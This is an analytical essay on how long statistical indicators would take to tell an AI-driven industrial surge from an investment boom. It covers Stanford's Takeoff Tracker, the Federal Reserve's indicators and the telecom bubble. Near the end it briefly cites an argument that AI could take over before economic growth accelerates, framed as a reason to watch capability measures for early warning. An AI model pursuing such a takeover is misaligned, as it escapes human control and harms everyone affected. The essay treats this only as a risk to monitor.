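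To test this properly, analysts can fit a straight line to the months since the change and compare its slope with the old growth rate. The slope is more certain when the errors are small and the months are spread over a longer period. With five months, the distances from the middle month are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and their squares add up to 10. With n months the total is close to n³/12, so the standard error of the slope is

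standard error = s × √(12 / n³)

where s is the typical monthly error. A common rule is to accept a rise as real if it exceeds 1.645 standard errors, which noise alone would do 5% of the time. If d is the true rise in monthly growth, it reaches that threshold after n months, where

n³ = 12 × (1.645 × s / d)²

With s at 2%, a rise of 1 point a month takes about 5 months to show, and a rise of 0.2 points a month takes about 15 months.

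These times are optimistic because the estimated rise has only an even chance of passing the detection threshold after n months. *Factors affecting the detection of trends* (Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues, 1998) gives a formula for how many years of measurements scientists need to detect a trend in ozone or ultraviolet light. It uses 3.3 instead of 1.645, which gives a 90% chance of detection. The table applies both versions to a series with 2% errors.

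| Rise in monthly growth | Extra growth in a year | Even chance | 90% chance | 90% chance, persistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 27% | 3 months | 5 months | 7 months |
| 1 point | 13% | 5 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 points | 6% | 8 months | 13 months | 18 months |
| 0.2 points | 2.4% | 15 months | 24 months | 34 months |

The calculation uses only the slope. If analysts also knew exactly where the old trend line would have been and when growth changed, the 12 in the calculation would become a 3 and the waits would be more than a third shorter. But they wouldn't know when a surge began, and testing many possible starting dates makes them more likely to mistake noise for a change.

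A change can be easier to detect if analysts decide in advance what kind to look for. In *Power Computations for Intervention Analysis*, McLeod and Vingilis (2005) compared a test for a sudden jump to a new level with a general test for any departure from a forecast. The general test could be much less likely to detect the jump.

### What lengthens the wait

Publication lag adds to these times, but noise often matters more. If Japanese machine-tool orders had monthly errors of 6%, which is plausible for a series that fell 8% between September and October 2026, a rise of 1 point a month would take about 17 months to detect with 90% probability. The 11-day publication lag would add little to that. With monthly errors of 1%, the same rise would be detectable after five months of data, so even with a two-month lag, analysts would detect it about ten months sooner.

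Errors also tend to persist. A month of unusually strong orders often precedes another, and a run of strong months looks like a trend. If φ is the correlation between one month's error and the next, the wait grows by a factor of

((1 + φ) / (1 − φ))^(1/3)

A correlation of 0.5 lengthens the detection time by 44%, as in the last column of the table, and a correlation of 0.8 roughly doubles it. The correlation is also hard to measure. Weatherhead and colleagues calculated that an ozone trend at Tateno in Japan would take 13.6 years to detect. With only two years of data to estimate the correlation, the plausible range would be 9 to 20 years.

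When a series wanders without returning to a fixed trend, waiting for more data may hardly help. McLeod and Vingilis discuss measurements from a chemical process that two models fit about equally well. In one model the effects of random errors fade, and in the other they are permanent. Having 50 observations after a sudden jump instead of five raises the chance of detecting the jump under the first model but barely changes it under the second. Machinery orders could behave like either model over an investment cycle, so a second, unrelated series may be more useful than another two years of the first.

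Weatherhead and colleagues found that a sudden break in the data, such as one caused by a new measuring instrument, could also lengthen the time needed to detect a trend by 50% or more. A new tariff or customs code could have the same effect in trade data.

Watching more series creates more false alarms. If an analyst tests 12 independent series and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 46%. A stricter threshold for each series would bring the overall chance back to about 5%, but detection would take roughly a fifth longer. Alternatively, the analyst could wait until at least three of the 12 series crossed the original threshold, which would happen by chance only 2% of the time. This approach works only if the series are independent. Data-center construction, server imports and transformer orders all rise with the same AI build-out, so alarms from all three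 are hardly stronger evidence than an alarm from one.

### Stanford's Takeoff Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a public set of AI indicators on 10 June 2026. One part, the Takeoff Tracker, monitors 12 US data series for signs of explosive growth. It builds on a 2021 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, who proposed six tests of whether an "economic singularity" was approaching and concluded that one was not near.

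*Tracking the economic singularity*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, fits a straight-line trend to each series up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and allows for persistent errors. It then simulates many paths each series might have taken after 2019 if nothing unusual had happened, and compares the average of the latest year of real data with the simulated range. An average between the 80th and 95th percentiles counts as mild evidence of takeoff, and one at or above the 95th counts as strong evidence. An average at or below the 20th percentile counts against takeoff, and anything else is neutral.

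| Indicator | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output, output per hour and total factor productivity (three series) | Neutral | Neutral |
| Real interest rates | Neutral | Mild |
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Strong |
| Capital's share along the whole supply chain (two series) | Neutral | Neutral |
| Computing and other information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Mild |
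| Software as a share of software and research | Mild | Mild |
| Software and research as a share of business assets | Strong | Strong |
| Growth in primary energy use | Neutral | Neutral |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Mild |

Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. The July readings come from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), a page the lab had renamed the Transformation Tracker by then. In both months the lab saw no decisive evidence overall.

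By chance alone, 20% of readings, or 2.4 out of 12, should reach the 80th percentile. Five did in June and six in July. If the series were independent, six or more would do so only 2% of the time, which looks like evidence that something has changed.

But much of the excess arises because the researchers' simulations hold each trend flat after 2010, even if the series was rising until 2019. For example, a share that climbs steadily by 0.2 percentage points a year from 1997 to 2026 ends 3.2 points above its 2010 level. If the simulated values typically vary by 1.5 points, their 95th percentile is about 2.5 points above the 2010 level, so the share counts as strong evidence even though its growth has not sped up.

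The lab describes both strong readings, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, as continuing their historical upward trends. It deliberately chose a flat line as the baseline because it counts a continuing trend as evidence. That makes sense for testing whether the economy has been moving towards automation for decades, but it is much less useful for finding out whether AI has recently changed anything. A second version of the test, with the old trends extended as the baseline, would answer that question better.

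Averaging growth over a year reduces noise, but changes take longer to show. If growth in electricity generation jumped from 2% to 12%, the one-year average would be only 4.5% after three months.

The two energy readings are the most relevant to physical production. The lab describes the rise in electricity growth as a "slight uptick", and a series with no real change would fall in the mild range 15% of the time. A hot summer could also cause the uptick. Primary energy covers all fuels, including petrol for cars and gas for heating, so extra demand from data centers affects it less. It can also fall for unrelated reasons, such as solar panels replacing a coal plant. The plant burns roughly three units of energy for each unit of electricity it produces, so the switch can reduce primary energy use while electricity generation stays the same.

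A more original measure is the share of a product's price that goes to capital along its whole supply chain. If a company sells a $100 device, it might pay $30 in wages, keep $30 as the return on its buildings and machines, and spend $40 on parts. If its suppliers split their $40 equally between workers and capital, capital receives $50 of the $100. The share would reach 100% only if machines made the device, its parts and the machines that produced them, all without paid workers, so it is close to a direct measure of self-reinforcing production. In electronics, the share was flat or falling slightly. But a rise wouldn't be conclusive, because a chip shortage that increased profits could raise the share without any automation.

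### The Federal Reserve's indicators

In a July 2026 note, Soto and colleagues at the US Federal Reserve arrange their indicators in the order they would expect a major new technology to affect them. In this sequence, AI first becomes more capable and cheaper, then companies invest in it and adopt it, and only later do productivity and employment change.

Soto and colleagues conclude that the data fit "a buildout phase". Investment was booming and more companies were using AI, but they saw no broad change in productivity or the labour market. They might change their view if there were a lasting shift in employment among workers exposed to AI, if productivity rose along with the investment, or if the gap in productivity growth widened between industries highly exposed to AI and other industries.

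That last test suits AI that does office work, but it could mislead in an industrial surge. The note classes information, finance and professional services as highly exposed, manufacturing as medium, and construction, utilities and transport as low. If robots began to build factories, productivity would rise fastest in industries with medium or low exposure, and the gap could narrow. An analyst looking for a surge should therefore track productivity in construction and manufacturing separately.

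The note also has no numerical cut-offs, so two people could read the same data differently. Stanford's rules are easier to check, but the Federal Reserve's ordering gives a better idea of what should happen next. For example, if technology companies' capital spending kept rising while the number of construction starts levelled off, Soto and colleagues would suspect either a shortage of supplies or a shift towards software. Figures for company spending also need careful reading, because only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025 was servers and networking gear. Much of the rest serves its warehouses and deliveries.

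Neither set includes factory construction, machine tools or robots, so both are more useful for tracking AI's effect on the existing economy than for detecting the physical expansion that would define a surge.

### What would separate a surge from a boom

| | Investment boom | Industrial surge |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Computing and its suppliers | Most manufacturing, including firms that sell nothing to data centers |
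| Prices and volumes | Prices rise first, and volumes level off once buyers have enough | Tonnes, megawatts and machines keep growing after shortages ease |
| Factories and robots | One round of expansion | Repeated rounds, with few extra workers |
| Output | May never justify the investment | Rises as plants open and supports the next round |

An analyst could measure how broad the growth is by taking 20 manufacturing industries with few links to computing and counting how many are growing faster than their own long-run median. In ordinary times about 10 would be. If the industries were independent, 15 or more would be by chance only 2% of the time. But a recovery from a recession lifts most industries together, so output would also have to pass its previous peak. Hours worked can also help tell a surge from a recovery, since factories usually rehire in a recovery, whereas in a surge production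 could grow much faster than employment.

Comparing output with earlier investment is probably the hardest test for a boom to pass. American manufacturers produce about 48 cents of value added a year for each dollar of buildings and equipment, according to figures that Davidson and Hadshar use. At that rate, if companies put $100 billion into new factories, annual value added should eventually rise by about $48 billion. A rise of only $5 billion would suggest that much of the new equipment was idle or had replaced old machines.

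The ratio of capital to output is harder to interpret, which is partly why the Stanford Digital Economy Lab left it out, although Nordhaus had proposed it. Companies may accumulate machines before production increases, so the ratio may rise at first. Once a surge matures, each unit of capital should produce more, so the ratio should fall. A rise followed by a fall would fit a surge better than a continuous rise.

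The next table shows how long this evidence might take to arrive in a hypothetical surge that begins with machine orders in January 2027. The growth rates and errors are assumptions, and the dates allow for the usual publication lag, a 90% chance of detection, and a correlation of 0.5 between errors.

| Evidence | Starts to rise | Extra growth a month | Monthly error | Lag | Established by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
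| Machine-tool orders | January 2027 | 4 points | 6% | 11 days | End of October 2027 |
| Factory construction | July 2027 | 2 points | 2% | 1 month | March 2028 |
| Industrial electricity sales | January 2029 | 1 point | 2% | 2 months | February 2030 |

An ordinary boom in factory building could produce the first two results. Only the third shows that new plants are running, and it comes more than three years after the first orders. The wait would be shorter if companies converted existing factories, as American carmakers did in the Second World War. Details of who was buying the machines could also give an earlier clue.

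Evidence that arrives before output does can still change the estimated probability of a surge. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a surge has begun at 5%, then sees a result four times as likely in a surge as in a boom. The probability rises to about 17%. A second, independent result of the same strength would raise it to 46%. But if the second result only repeats the first, as server imports largely repeat data-center construction, the probability stays close to 17%. Even record spending on data centers, whatever its size, is almost as likely in a boom as in a surge, so it should hardly change the estimate.

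### The telecom boom of 1996 to 2001

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American local telephone markets to more competition, and companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Many investors believed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs found in 1998 that traffic had grown that fast briefly around 1995 and 1996, but its growth had since slowed to roughly a doubling each year.

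Engineers were also learning to send many more signals through each fibre, so capacity grew even faster than the length of cable. By common estimates, about 5% or less of the fibre was in use by 2002. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest network owners, went bankrupt that year, and investment by telephone companies fell steeply.

The boom lasted about five years, several times longer than it takes to detect a large change in growth. A statistical test on equipment orders would have correctly found that growth had risen, and more months of data would have made that finding more certain, but neither could have shown that the demand would last.

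The breadth of growth would have been a better guide. Growth in American factory output was heavily concentrated in computers, chips and communications equipment. Electricity sales rose by only about 2.5% a year between 1996 and 2000, despite claims that the internet was using a lot of power. Volume figures, however, could have misled analysts, because statisticians count a faster computer as more output than a slower one. The measured volume of computing equipment therefore soared even where the number of machines grew much less. For physical production, it is safer to check such indexes against tonnes, megawatts or numbers of machines.

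National productivity data would also have falsely signaled a surge. *Measuring AI's economic impact* (Coyle, 2025) notes that digital technologies nearly doubled American productivity growth to 2.5% in the late 1990s. That gain was real, and the cables eventually proved useful, but neither led to self-reinforcing industrial growth. The share of fibre carrying traffic exposed the overbuilding. For a factory boom, the equivalent measure would be the hours the new machines run, and for data centers, it would be their power use and chip rental prices.

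### AI progress that leaves little physical trace

Physical data could also fail to show rapid progress in AI. Better software lets the same chips do more work, and better chips do more work with the same electricity. If AI's work per kilowatt-hour grew tenfold in a year, a country could have ten times as much AI without a new power station.

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate the size of this effect in the United States. Spending on AI computing grew by about 144% a year in 2024 and 2025, and the amount of computing grew by about 213%. AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year.

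The quality adjustment for AI services is based on prices. The price of a fixed amount of text from a model of fixed ability fell by about 97% a year. Models' answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so Korinek and McKelvey reduce the fall to 94%, which means a dollar bought about 16 times as much as the year before. Spending on these services grew about 2.4-fold a year, and 2.4 × 16 gives the roughly 39-fold annual growth they report. For training new models, they use an estimate that the computing needed for a given result falls by two thirds a year.

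Over the two years, quality-adjusted output rose about 570-fold on these figures, while computing rose about tenfold. AI's estimated electricity bill rose from $2.3 billion to $11.9 billion, which suggests that AI used about five times as much electricity if prices changed little. Each unit of AI output would then have needed about 1% of the electricity it needed in 2023.

The 570-fold figure probably overstates the gain in useful work. Korinek and McKelvey assume that a model's value depends on its benchmark scores, a link they acknowledge is uncertain. They also had to guess that companies split their computing equally between training and serving customers. But even if the true gain were a tenth as large, AI output would have grown more than ten times as fast as electricity use.

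The same figures show that companies used the savings from greater efficiency to run far more AI, and both hardware and electricity use still grew enormously. AI progress would leave little physical trace only if software kept improving while companies stopped adding hardware, perhaps because they couldn't get grid connections. In that case, flat electricity use would be weak evidence that AI had stalled.

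The larger risk is that the warning comes late. An AI system good enough to run factories or control robots could arrive as a software update on chips that already exist. Construction and trade data would not show its arrival, and the first physical sign would be the orders that companies placed afterwards. Korinek and McKelvey warn that national accounts could also change abruptly. Falling prices now hide much of AI's growth, but if AI became a close substitute for human workers, its price might stop falling and the growth could suddenly appear in the statistics.

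A surge would show up even later in output data. Coyle calls GDP growth a lagging indicator "at best", and points out that steam power and electricity took decades to register in official statistics. Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that AI could take over before growth accelerates. If he is right, waiting for proof of a surge would be a poor safety policy, and warning would have to come from measures of what AI systems can do.

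History gives some support to the opposite view. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for times when world output doubled much faster than it ever had before. Apart from some apparent exceptions before 3000 BC, each fast doubling followed one that took no more than four times as long. If that pattern held, output would double over about four years, or grow 19% a year, before it doubled in a single year. Such growth would be obvious in physical data. But the precedents come from economies that depended on human workers, and the estimates for early periods are very rough.

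A very fast surge would at least be quick to detect. If a series with 2% errors began to double every year, its monthly growth would rise by almost 6 percentage points. Even with persistent errors and a one-month lag, analysts would probably detect the change in about five months, when production would be roughly 30% higher.
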